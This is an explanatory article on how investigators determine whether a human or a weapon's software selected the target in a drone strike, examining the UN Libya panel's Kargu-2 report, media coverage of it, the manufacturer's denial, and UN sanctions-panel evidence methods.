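# Investigating after an attack whether a human selected the target

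## What has to be shown to establish that a human selected the target?

Some armed drones and missiles carry software that can find a target and steer the weapon into it without a person's help. After a strike, military analysts, United Nations experts, prosecutors or journalists may want to know whether a person or the software chose what the weapon hit. This question is separate from attribution, which identifies the state, unit or person that carried out the attack. An army can admit that it launched a drone while it remains unclear how the target was chosen.

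Suppose that two identical drones hit the same truck, a minute apart. A pilot several kilometres away steered one, watching the truck on a screen. The other had no link to anybody, and dived when its onboard software recognised a truck in the camera feed. Each leaves a crater, scorched metal and fragments of the same motor. The size and shape of a crater depend on the warhead, the ground, and the speed and angle of impact, all of which can be the same in both strikes. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, attributes the difficulty of telling such strikes apart to autonomy being mostly in the code. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may look alike from the outside, and autonomy may be only a setting on a drone that a pilot can also fly.

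### Pilot, coordinates or software

An engagement is one attack by a weapon on a target. Target selection is the choice of the particular object or person to strike, as distinct from the choice of an area, a destination or a class of objects. The mode of control is how the target was selected in a given engagement, and there are three possible modes.

A remote pilot may select the target, usually by watching video from the drone's camera. A person may instead enter coordinates before launch, and the drone flies to them with nobody watching. If a building stands at those coordinates, entering them amounts to selecting it, since it will still be there when the drone arrives. Entering coordinates may not amount to selecting a truck, because trucks move. If a truck happens to pull up at the coordinates after launch, the person selected only the place, and neither the person nor the software selected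 the truck. The remaining possibility is that the weapon's software selects the target by comparing what its sensors pick up with a target class, a category of object, such as trucks, that its makers have trained it to find. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it is an autonomous weapon.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through its last stretch of flight to a target that a human has already selected. It is easy to confuse with software that selects the target itself. For example, a pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the truck in the middle of the picture and flies the drone into it, even if the radio link drops. The mode of control is still remote piloting because the pilot selected the target.

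Military writers also describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". In Kallenborn's usage, a human is "in the loop" when a person selects and engages the targets, and "on the loop" when the system chooses targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous under the most widely cited definitions. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Evidence that the software selected the target therefore doesn't establish that nobody could have stopped the attack, which has to be shown separately.

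### Five claims inside one sentence

The sentence "the drone chose its own target" can mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. Weapons of this type can select targets.
2. This particular unit carried the software to do so.
3. The function was active on this flight.
4. The software chose the object that the drone struck.
5. No human approved that choice or could have stopped it.

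If the unpiloted drone's warhead fails, soldiers may recover the drone nearly whole. Technicians might then find an onboard computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, that can run image recognition without a link to the ground. It might hold a recognition model trained on trucks and code that can pass a recognised truck to the autopilot. These findings would show that this type of drone can select targets and that this unit carried the software, but not that anyone switched the function on. As Kallenborn points out, a human may still choose the targets of a drone with machine vision and a specialised AI chip. Even if the memory also holds a log of recognition running throughout the flight, the software may only have drawn boxes around trucks on a pilot's screen. If the log records that the software picked out this very truck, an operator may still have seen the box and pressed a key to confirm.

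People often infer the third or fourth claim from the first, particularly when the evidence is a manufacturer's brochure. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, did not make that inference when journalists asked him in 2021 about the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that a UN panel had reported on in Libya. He accepted that the drone could be used autonomously but said this did not show whether anyone had used it that way. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the article with his comments for students of the law of war.

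Each claim normally presupposes the ones before it, so if investigators show that a drone had no means of recognising a target, they can reject every stronger claim as well. Showing that it had such means would not prove those claims. Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but considers the presence of one inconclusive. This works well enough for drones that recognise objects in camera images, but not for every weapon. The ICRC notes that weapons can select targets without AI, using rudimentary technology that reacts to heat, weight or a radar signal.

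Another exception arises when the recognition software is not on the drone. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor captures the data that points to a candidate target, another component validates it and a third attacks, with these roles shifting as circumstances change. In such a network, the software that picked the truck could run on a computer that investigators never see. They could then learn little from an empty memory in the wreck about whether a machine had made the choice.

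The last claim is the hardest to establish because it requires showing both that nobody approved the target and that nobody could have stopped the drone at the end. Evidence that the enemy had jammed the drone's radio link supports only the second, since an operator may have approved the truck before the link failed. If the link was working, somebody could have intervened, but the link alone does not show that anybody was looking at the screen.

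### Showing that a person did select the target

To show that a person selected the truck, investigators need positive evidence, such as a stored command that marks this truck, a video link that was live during the approach together with steering inputs that followed the truck as it moved, or a witness who picked the target or saw somebody else pick it. Finding no sign that software chose the truck is not enough. Fire may have destroyed the drone's memory, or the drone may have been flying to coordinates that someone entered for another purpose before the truck arrived.

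The trace also has to concern the object struck. A take-off command shows that a human launched the drone, and a waypoint shows that a human sent it somewhere. A radio receiver in the wreck shows only that a pilot could have steered the drone, just as recognition software shows only that the drone could have selected a target itself. Investigators still have to establish that the radio link was working on this flight and that someone used it to choose this truck.

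If a drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that no pilot was controlling it. Kallenborn also regards it as strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously, but a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no outside commands either, and Kallenborn acknowledges in another context that preset satellite-navigation routes can mimic more sophisticated behaviour. Only an examination of what the drone's computer and sensors could do will show whether it operated autonomously or flew to preset coordinates.

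Evidence that people controlled a weapon does not by itself establish that a human selected the target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways for people to control an autonomous weapon without picking its targets. They can limit the type of target, the area and the duration of the flight, keep civilians out of the area, or supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. A commander who released a drone for ten minutes over an evacuated stretch of road, with instructions to attack only trucks, exercised a good deal of control but did not select the truck it hit. An official statement that "our forces were in control throughout" may be true of such an attack, so it does not settle what kind of control they exercised.

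When no trace of either kind survives, the mode of control is unknown, because a lack of evidence for one mode does not establish the other.

### Cases where the answer depends on the definition

Investigators could know every fact about some engagements and still disagree about whether a human selected the target, because the key terms have no settled meaning. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the American debate.

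The ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon is the most useful one for an investigator because it explains how the weapon works. In this description, the weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. It strikes when information from its sensors matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The profile may consist of a shape, an infrared or radar signature, or the speed and direction of a kind of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. This suggests a practical test of whether anybody knew, at the moment of the last human input, which object the weapon was going to hit.

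Suppose a human sends a drone to a road junction with software that attacks any truck it finds there. This is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's description, since the human set the destination and the target profile, and the software matched a particular truck to that profile. The army that launched it might still say, without necessarily lying, that its officers selected the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, shows that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. The phrase may cover both the operator's choice of a category and the system's search for an instance of it, so that human and machine select together, or it may cover only the search, so that the machine selects alone. The narrower reading is better for an inquiry into one strike. As Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), deciding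 that rocket launchers are legitimate targets does not establish whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher. The system makes that identification after launch, and a mistaken strike on a civilian vehicle would occur at this step.

The case is harder if the operator has seen a particular column of six trucks and sends the drone against it, leaving the software to pick one of the six. Although the software strictly speaking chose the truck, the US directive has a separate category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the column looks like such a group. A body of government experts that meets in Geneva to discuss these weapons made a similar distinction in September 2026. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, its chair separated a group of targets that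 the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. Only a system that chooses within a class fits the experts' description of an autonomous weapon. The drone, its software and the burnt truck could be the same in both cases. The difference would lie in what the operator had seen and ordered, which examining the wreckage alone could not establish.

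There is more agreement about the drone whose pilot picks the truck and whose software completes the dive. The ICRC says that autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives "fire and forget" missiles and homing munitions that lock on after launch as examples of semi-autonomous weapons. Human selection is hard to prove in this case because the camera, the processor and much of the tracking software may be the same as in a drone that finds trucks for itself. The decisive fact is whether a pilot marked the target on a screen. If the pilot marks one truck and the tracker slips to the truck beside it, the pilot did not select the truck that the drone hit. It would be odd to say that the software selected it either, because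 Sari defines selecting as preferring one candidate to others by some criterion, and the tracker only failed to follow the marked truck. Such a strike is better described as a human selection that the weapon carried out wrongly.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. It dates from the 1980s, can fly for up to nine hours, and attacks air-defence radars. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. As Sari describes it in the Lieber Institute article, people decided in advance that active hostile radars were military objectives, compiled the library and set the level of confidence required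 for a match, while the weapon gathered the signals, assessed the match and selected the individual radar.

A Harpy used like this fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, and its manufacturer has called it one. Others have long called such drones loitering munitions and kept "autonomous" for something newer. McDonald attributes the dispute to a line between automated and autonomous that has moved over the decades. The ICRC accepts that the broad definition also covers land mines, since a mine reacts to whoever steps on it and the person who laid it does not choose the victim. Investigators have an easier task with weapons like these. A mine has no piloted mode, so once they know that one exploded under someone's foot, they know how the victim became the target. If a quadcopter can switch between modes, identifying its type establishes only the first of the five claims.

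The most recent definition agreed by governments widens this gap. On 4 September 2026 the Geneva experts adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that depends on whether a system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with lethal results, without intervention by a human operating it. The chair recorded that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, and that any system with the capability is included when somebody uses it. By that wording, the drone that hit the truck under a pilot's control is a lethal autonomous weapon system if it also has a mode in which it could have found the truck itself. A report that such a weapon "was used" in an attack could therefore be correct even if a pilot chose the target.

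## What did the UN panel report about the Kargu-2 in Libya, and on what evidence?

The claim that an autonomous weapon first hunted people in Libya comes from two sentences in a 548-page report on sanctions, the *Final report* (2021) of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel's six specialists monitor the arms embargo and other sanctions for the Security Council. Their report describes how one side in the country's civil war pursued the other's retreating troops in 2020. Among the weapons it names is the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives on its target. A pilot can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

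The retreating troops belonged to Khalifa Haftar, whose forces had attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord (GNA), in April 2019. By the end of that year the two sides had reached a stalemate. The GNA had Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, armed drones that crews fly remotely from the ground, but Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems easily shot them down. Turkey then signed a military agreement with the GNA and sent frigates, air-defence systems and advisers. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. GNA forces retook the western coast in April and had driven Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

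### The wording of paragraphs 63 to 65

In paragraph 63, the panel wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles", meaning drones like the TB2, "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It grouped other loitering munitions with the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, and described this as a "fire, forget and find" capability.

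Because the first sentence uses "or", it would still be true if TB2s, which have pilots, had carried out every attack on the convoys. In paragraph 64, though, the panel wrote of "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". The panel therefore did assert, across the two paragraphs, that lethal autonomous weapons systems took part. The natural reading is that these included the Kargu-2, but the panel named it as an example of a class, and it recorded two other loitering munitions in Libya that spring.

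One of these was the Warmate, whose supplier and user the panel could not identify. The other was the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone from the previous section. The panel's table of deliveries to the GNA's side lists it with the date 6 April 2020. If a single Harpy had dived on one of Haftar's radars, the panel could correctly have written that a lethal autonomous weapon system had attacked his forces, even if no Kargu-2 had selected a target.

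By "remotely engaged", the panel probably meant attacked by an aircraft with nobody on board. It used "remote" loosely, noting at the end of paragraph 64 that Haftar's units had no real protection from "remote air attacks" and crediting "remote air technology" in paragraph 65 with turning the war in the GNA's favour. If this reading is right, the phrase is not evidence for or against a remote pilot.

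The panel did not write who had "programmed" the weapons, or when. If STM's engineers did it at the factory, the sentence describes software that every Kargu-2 of that version carried, but if a crew did it before take-off, it describes the mode they chose for the flight. A drone that can attack "without requiring" a radio link may still have one, with a pilot watching the video. Even when a weapon attacks without a link, a human may have selected the target, as when a missile locks on before launch. Only the word "find" suggests that the drone searched for a target itself, and the panel used that word to describe a "capability".

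If the second sentence is accurate, it establishes the first two of the five claims in the previous section: this type of weapon could select targets, and the units in Libya carried the software to do so. It may also support the third claim, that the function was active in flight, if "programmed" refers to what crews did before launch. The three paragraphs contain no evidence for the fourth and fifth claims. The panel did not identify any object that software had chosen, and it did not address whether a person approved the attacks or could have stopped them.

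The panel also did not tie any death to a Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 were air-defence systems, because the phrase follows a mention of the Pantsir systems and the sentence continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which can only describe equipment. James Vincent of The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprints, took the casualties to be losses among Haftar's forces in general.

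It is doubtful that autonomous weapons destroyed even the Pantsirs. The panel credited the two kinds of weapon jointly with defeating them. *Lethal Stalkers* (2020), from the open-source blog T-Intelligence, names piloted TB2s as the likely attackers, although the Pantsir's missiles reach up to 24 kilometres and the TB2's munitions only 14. It suggests that Turkey exploited the Pantsir crews' inexperience. The Harpy does not explain every loss, because it needs a radar signal to home in on, and a Pantsir crew in a passive electro-optical role tracks aircraft by camera with the radar off.

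### Annex 30 and the panel's sources

The panel cited annex 30 after naming the drone. The annex is a single page headed "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", placed between similar pages on a rocket launcher and a fighter aircraft. The panel explained that such infographics set out the details and evidence of major embargo violations. The violation here is the delivery of the drone to Libya, for which the panel held Turkey responsible in its table. Annex 30 therefore supports a finding that the drone was supplied to Libya, which does not show how a crew used it there.

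The panel called the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition" in the annex and the table, where it was documenting a breach of the embargo, but used the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the narrative.

The table gives 27 May 2020 as the date the panel identified the delivery, but the drones may have arrived well before then. The prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March 2020, and news reports nearly always place the Kargu-2 attack in that month. The panel wrote only that the pursuit of the convoys came "subsequently" and gave no date for it. Paragraphs 63 to 65 contain no date, place or target for any Kargu-2 strike, so there is no particular engagement for which anyone could investigate how the weapon was controlled.

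The panel was not trying to investigate one. Its account of the offensive comes under the heading "Impact on conflict dynamics" and serves to illustrate how breaches of the embargo had changed the war. A footnote to that heading lists the sources for all six paragraphs together:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by the UN's mission in Libya
- a policy brief by Ioannis Sotirios Ioannou and Zenonas Tziarras
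- the panel's own continuing analysis
- an article by Jason Pack and Wolfgang Pusztai
- commentary on social media

The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, but the next sentence, on the jamming of Haftar's drones, has one that reads "Confidential source".

These sources differ in what they could have known. *Turning the Tide* (Pack and Pusztai, 2020) covers the military, logistical and technological side of the whole war for Tripoli, so it is unlikely to establish which mode the crew of one small drone had chosen. Commentators on social media probably wouldn't know either. A confidential military source might, such as an officer who had launched Kargu-2s and could have told the panel how the crews set them. In that case, the second sentence would be based on good evidence that nobody outside the panel can check. But it could equally be based on STM's advertising, and readers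 can't tell which from the footnote.

The pandemic also restricted the panel's travel, and it went to Libya in late November 2020, more than five months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. Turkey, which had supplied the drones, either did not answer the panel's enquiries about arms supplies or answered without detail. The liaison officer for Haftar's army, which had come under attack, did not reply to the panel's letters.

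The panel described individual attacks in more detail than it described the Kargu-2's use. For the air strike on Tripoli's military academy on 4 January 2020, it gave the date, the place and the number of dead, and annexed a technical inspection by the GNA's military engineers, who had collected fragments and identified a Chinese laser-guided missile. For an attack that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, it had images of the destruction but declined to name the type or origin of the munitions because the resolution was too low. Given this caution about naming a munition, the panel would presumably have wanted more than a general narrative before finding that software had selected a human target.

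### From the report to the headlines

The report is dated 8 March 2021, but most of the coverage came in late May and June. In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Zachary Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling with reporting the passage first. Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of its kind. An NPR story carried by WRVO (2021) quoted that sentence, noted that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths, and included doubts from the drone researcher Ulrike Franke as well as from McDonald.

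Other writers were less careful, and several changed the key sentence when they quoted it. Axios, in *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), replaced "remotely" with an ellipsis. It also took the experts to be implying that soldiers had probably died. CNET's text, which survives in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, left out the piloted aircraft without an ellipsis. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, made the same cut with an ellipsis in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, and stated that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. The original sentence could be true even if piloted aircraft had made every attack, but this cut turned it into a report of attacks by autonomous weapons alone.

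Some headlines were more certain than the articles beneath them. *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, by Steve Trimble, said in its text only that a drone in fully autonomous mode "may have" attacked. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) printed the panel's whole sentence and pointed out that the panel had not specified whether anybody was killed. The New York Times asked the United Nations about the report, but the UN declined to comment, according to the copy of the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

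Kallenborn and McDonald both accepted that the Kargu-2 could attack people autonomously, though they are usually cited as the two sides of the argument. Kallenborn told The Verge that the UN report "heavily implies" autonomous use, but said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the weapon had attacked people autonomously. For Kallenborn, the open question was whether at least one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans. McDonald pointed out that missiles and howitzers had been firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to assign casualties to any single system.

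Kallenborn is right about what the panel implied. It would have had little reason to describe how the weapons were programmed if it thought crews had flown them by hand. But an implication in a background narrative is much weaker than a finding, and the panel gave no sign that it thought it had documented a historic first. Its report's summary covers the ceasefire, the oil blockade, the embargo and fuel smuggling, but does not mention autonomous weapons.

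The French defence website Theatrum Belli went further than McDonald. In *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, it objected that the panel had gathered its evidence mostly from a distance, through testimony and social media. It argued that the panel could hardly assert that the drones had operated on their own without equipment to intercept their radio traffic. This somewhat undervalues the panel's sources, since testimony from the right officer would be better evidence than an intercept, but it is a fair objection to anyone who treats the passage as proof.

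The Lieber Institute at West Point wrote of "a possible use" in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, but some of the literature now treats the passage as fact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, presents Libya as one of the first documented cases of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. It also misdates the attack to 2021, the year of the panel's report, which is the only report it cites for the attack. The panel sent the Security Council further final reports with its *Letter dated 24 May 2022* and its *Letter dated 6 December 2024*, and presented another in May 2026, which Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) summarises.

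### The manufacturer's denial

STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, part of Shephard Media's coverage of the IDEF 2021 arms fair. This is a stronger claim than denying that anyone had used the capability. If STM was right, no Kargu-2 could have selected a target in Libya or anywhere else, and all five claims fail for this drone.

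The company's advertising had given a different impression. According to STM material quoted by The Verge, "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" enabled the drone to act against fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and people. The title of STM's product page, which Theatrum Belli links to, described the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone. The advertising and the denial can both be true if "autonomous" meant that the drone could fly, recognise and track by itself, but a person still had to order the strike. In that case the Kargu-2 has terminal guidance but does not select targets, and "find" in the panel's summary is a mistake.

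STM had a commercial interest in both statements. It could help sales by making the drone sound intelligent, and it could limit the damage from newspapers calling it a killer robot by saying it was under human control. STM also belongs to the Turkish state, which the panel had just held responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo, so its statements should be treated as close to those of the accused government.

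The denial still has some value as evidence, because nobody knows better than STM what software it shipped, and others can test its claim about the design. An independent engineer could check whether a Kargu-2 would attack an object that no operator had marked. The drone would have to be the version that flew in Libya, because a later update could add or remove the function. STM would know only what Libyan or Turkish crews told it about how they used the drone. Without such a test or any flight records, the denial and the brochure are both weak evidence, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss the denial because it came from STM while believing the brochure, which also came from STM.

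### What would have settled the question

An investigator would first have needed to identify a specific strike, including when and where it happened and what it hit. Fragments of the airframe would have shown only that a Kargu-2 was there, not which mode it was in, because the drone can also be piloted.

The best evidence would have been an unexploded drone with its memory intact and some record of the mode in which it was flying. The next best would have been records from the ground control units, which might have shown whether the crew had live video and whether anybody marked a target. The GNA's forces or their Turkish advisers held those units. The panel was able to print a technical report that the GNA produced on a strike against GNA cadets, but requesting records of the GNA's own attacks would have been more awkward.

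Radio intercepts of the kind Theatrum Belli referred to would have been especially useful for an attack on a convoy, because preset coordinates are a poor way to hit a moving truck. If an intercept covering the whole flight had shown no commands from the ground, and the drone had hit a moving truck, the most likely explanation would be that its software had found the truck. The investigator would still have to check that the crew had not marked the truck before take-off and that the receiver was close enough to pick up any commands.

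The simplest evidence would have been testimony from someone who had launched one of the drones. The panel may have had such testimony from its confidential military sources. If so, it could have written that a member of a launch crew had described the setting, without identifying the person, and the sentence about programming would have been much better supported.

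## How do UN sanctions panels investigate the use of weapons?

The panel that described the Kargu-2 in Libya is one of several groups that monitor sanctions for the United Nations. When the Security Council bans arms deliveries to a country, it often asks the Secretary-General to appoint a panel of experts to find out who is breaking the ban. A panel consists of a handful of outside specialists in fields such as weapons, finance and armed groups. The Libya panel has existed since 2011, and the Council must vote every year or so to extend its mandate. The experts report first to a committee of all Council members, and then to the Council.

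A panel cannot search warehouses, seize documents or make anyone answer questions. The Security Council calls on states to cooperate, but if they refuse, a panel can do little more than record the refusal. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya found Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in repeated non-compliance because they had cooperated so little with its enquiries.

### The rules of evidence

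A working group of the UN Security Council recommended methods for sanctions panels in a 2006 document, S/2006/997. The recommendations are not binding. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the Council took note of them "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same. The Libya panel has adopted them and, in an annex to its 2021 report, explained how it applies them.

The experts prefer to visit a site and photograph the evidence themselves. If they can't, they look for several independent sources that agree, and give most weight to participants and eyewitnesses. They read social media but don't use it as evidence until independent or technical sources corroborate it. However, they accept officials' public statements as fact unless they find something to the contrary. This is risky in a war. In 2019, for example, the panel itself noted that Haftar's side claimed to have destroyed fifteen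 Turkish TB2 drones, although reports put the number delivered at twelve.

When a weapon carries a serial or batch number, the panel sends a tracing request to the country that made it, asking who bought it. In June 2019, for example, GNA forces captured containers for Javelin anti-tank missiles from Haftar's troops. The panel used four serial numbers and two batch numbers to trace the missiles to France. The French government replied that the missiles were in Libya under a Council resolution on fighting terrorism, and that they were too damaged to use.

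The panel withholds the names of sources who would be in danger if named, and keeps their evidence in secure UN archives. It normally gives those it accuses a chance to reply before it publishes, unless warning them would, for example, put a source at risk or prompt someone to move assets. Five of the six experts must agree to the text of a report, and all six must agree before the panel recommends sanctions against a person or group.

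Further rules apply to explosive-weapon attacks on civilians. The panel must have at least three of ten listed kinds of evidence, which include two eyewitnesses or victims, an independent investigation by another organisation, satellite images, and technical evidence such as photographs of fragments. The photographs must come from at least two unrelated sources. The experts may study the crater or identify weapon parts to work out which side carried out an air strike, and the spray of earth around the impact can show the direction from which a shell came. The list does not mention flight logs, control station records or radio intercepts. The rules are meant to identify the party responsible, and they would not have applied to the Kargu-2 passage because it concerned attacks on troops.

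Within one paragraph, the panel describes its standard of proof for these cases as both "reasonable grounds to believe" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". Lawyers normally treat the second as a much higher standard.

### The Blue Arrow missile

During the night of 19 to 20 April 2019, an air strike hit GNA units on a road south-west of Al Aziziya, a town near Tripoli. The panel could not visit the site because UN staff travelled to Libya through Tunisia, which had arrested one of the panel's experts, Moncef Kartas, in March. On the UN Secretariat's advice, the panel stayed out of Tunisia, and therefore out of Libya, until late July. It worked from photographs of the debris that a confidential source had supplied.

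The debris showed that the missile's body narrowed at one point and had equally spaced securing bolts that faced backwards. The experts compared the photographs with a range of known air-to-surface missiles, and only the Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese missile that its makers had shown at the Paris Air Show, had both features. Pictures from other strikes around Tripoli that month, some of which the UN mission in Libya had obtained, showed similar parts.

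The panel next had to identify the aircraft. A missile like this needs what the panel calls ballistic pairing, in which engineers adapt the aircraft's software, sights and release system to the missile and then test the combination with live firings on an instrumented range. Nobody had identified such a range in Libya. The only aircraft there that the panel knew could fly at night were two of Haftar's attack helicopters, which could not fire a Blue Arrow with any accuracy. Of the aircraft the panel had identified in the country, only the Wing Loong II, a large Chinese armed drone, was paired with the missile.

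The panel then tried to identify who had supplied the missiles. According to the defence publisher Jane's, only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE used the missile. By early May the panel was "almost certain" that China had not supplied it directly, according to Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report*. The panel asked the Chinese government to help identify the supplier, as Lee reported in *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find*. The UAE was the obvious candidate because it had kept an earlier model of the Wing Loong at an air base in Libya since at least June 2016.

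On 3 August a Wing Loong II crashed near Abu Ghrayn with five Blue Arrows nearby, which confirmed the pairing that until then had only been inferred. The panel read serial numbers on three of the missiles from photographs and sent another request to China. It also wrote to the UAE, which did not reply. In its report that December, the panel found that the UAE had breached the embargo by passing on both the drone and the missile after buying them.

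The identification of the missile and the drone is convincing, especially after the crash. The attribution to the UAE is weaker, because the panel did not explain why it had excluded Kazakhstan and reported no result from tracing the serial numbers, which could have identified the buyer directly. The short list of users and the UAE's known presence in Libya are good circumstantial evidence, but a sales record would have been better.

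Fragments can also mislead. In 2017 the panel could not decide what kind of guided artillery shell had left some remnants in Libya. Jane's had identified the remnants as Russian, but a year later the panel concluded that they were Chinese. Identification was easier in June 2019, when GNA forces captured similar shells intact and in their packaging. One sealed container was marked "UAE Armed Forces" and had a contract number. The name of the explosive also helped, because the Chinese write it "A-IX-II" and the Russians "A-IX-2".

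### The missile debris in Kharkiv

A missile hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024, and within days the regional prosecutor's office showed journalists fragments that it said might be North Korean. Three members of the UN panel on North Korea travelled to Ukraine in April to inspect them. They concluded that the missile belonged to North Korea's Hwasong-11 series and found no evidence that Russia had made it, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024). Because North Korea is banned from exporting arms, this was enough to establish a breach of the embargo.

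The experts could not independently establish who launched the missile or from where. Ukraine gave them trajectory data indicating a launch from Russian territory, which they reported as Ukraine's information. They added only that Russian nationals had probably procured the missile if Russian forces had controlled it. The Russian state news agency TASS disputed the report (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine*, 2024).

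Ukraine had held the debris for more than three months by the time of the visit, so a sceptic could question the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence since its collection. However, Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, also examined the debris first-hand and made the same identification as the panel. Its report *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) also describes a 2024 production mark on one of the North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. Such a mark helps date a transfer, because a missile built in 2024 must have left North Korea after the embargo began in 2006.

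### Why supply is easier to establish than target selection

The embargo on Libya requires states to prevent the "direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer" of arms to the country. Delivering a weapon breaches it even if nobody ever fires the weapon, and regardless of how the weapon is controlled. On 2 May 2019, less than two weeks after the strike near Al Aziziya, the panel told the Council that the introduction of the Blue Arrow missile to Libya was a violation "by an as yet unconfirmed party", according to Middle East Eye's *UN finds likely use of armed drone in Libya by Haftar*. The experts could find a violation before they knew who had delivered the missile or whether Haftar's own forces had fired it.

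Debris is also better evidence of where a weapon came from than of how its target was chosen. Every Blue Arrow missile has the same arrangement of bolts, so an expert can compare a burnt fragment with an intact missile at an air show. A serial number also stays the same from manufacture to impact. But investigators have no similar reference for determining how a target was chosen.

If a weapon has only one mode of control, as a land mine does, its type reveals that mode. A ballistic missile such as the Hwasong-11 flies to a point someone set before launch, so the experts in the Kharkiv case could have identified the mode of control without knowing who fired the missile.

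The Libya panel investigated who was operating the Wing Loongs. It reasoned that crews need months of technical and simulator training, which was beyond the known capability of the Libyan forces on either side. It noted that six Emirati servicemen had died at the Jufra air base in September 2019, and that their ranks (a captain, four warrant officers and a sergeant) would fit a drone team. It also confirmed that operators controlled the drone over a satellite link. This evidence supports the view that Emirati crews flew the drones remotely. The panel did not say who had picked the target in any of the April strikes, or what the crew could see at the time. It did not need to, because the UAE's breach was the same whoever had chosen the targets.

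### Travel, letters and vetoes

Government obstruction can make even questions of supply hard for the experts to answer, and the UN's own rules add to the difficulty. In 2019 the panel complained that it had to give 25 days' notice of a visit and prove it had meetings arranged for the whole trip, which left no time to find new sources on the spot. The notice period would also seriously hamper the examination of a strike, because soldiers or scrap collectors may clear the site within days.

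The UN's financial difficulties have since limited the Libya panel's travel too. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024) records two trips to the country that year under its current mandate. The second trip was shorter and included fewer experts because of the financial difficulties, which also contributed to the postponement of a planned visit to Benghazi, in Haftar's territory. Libyan officials granted the experts six-month, multiple-entry visas only once during the mandate.

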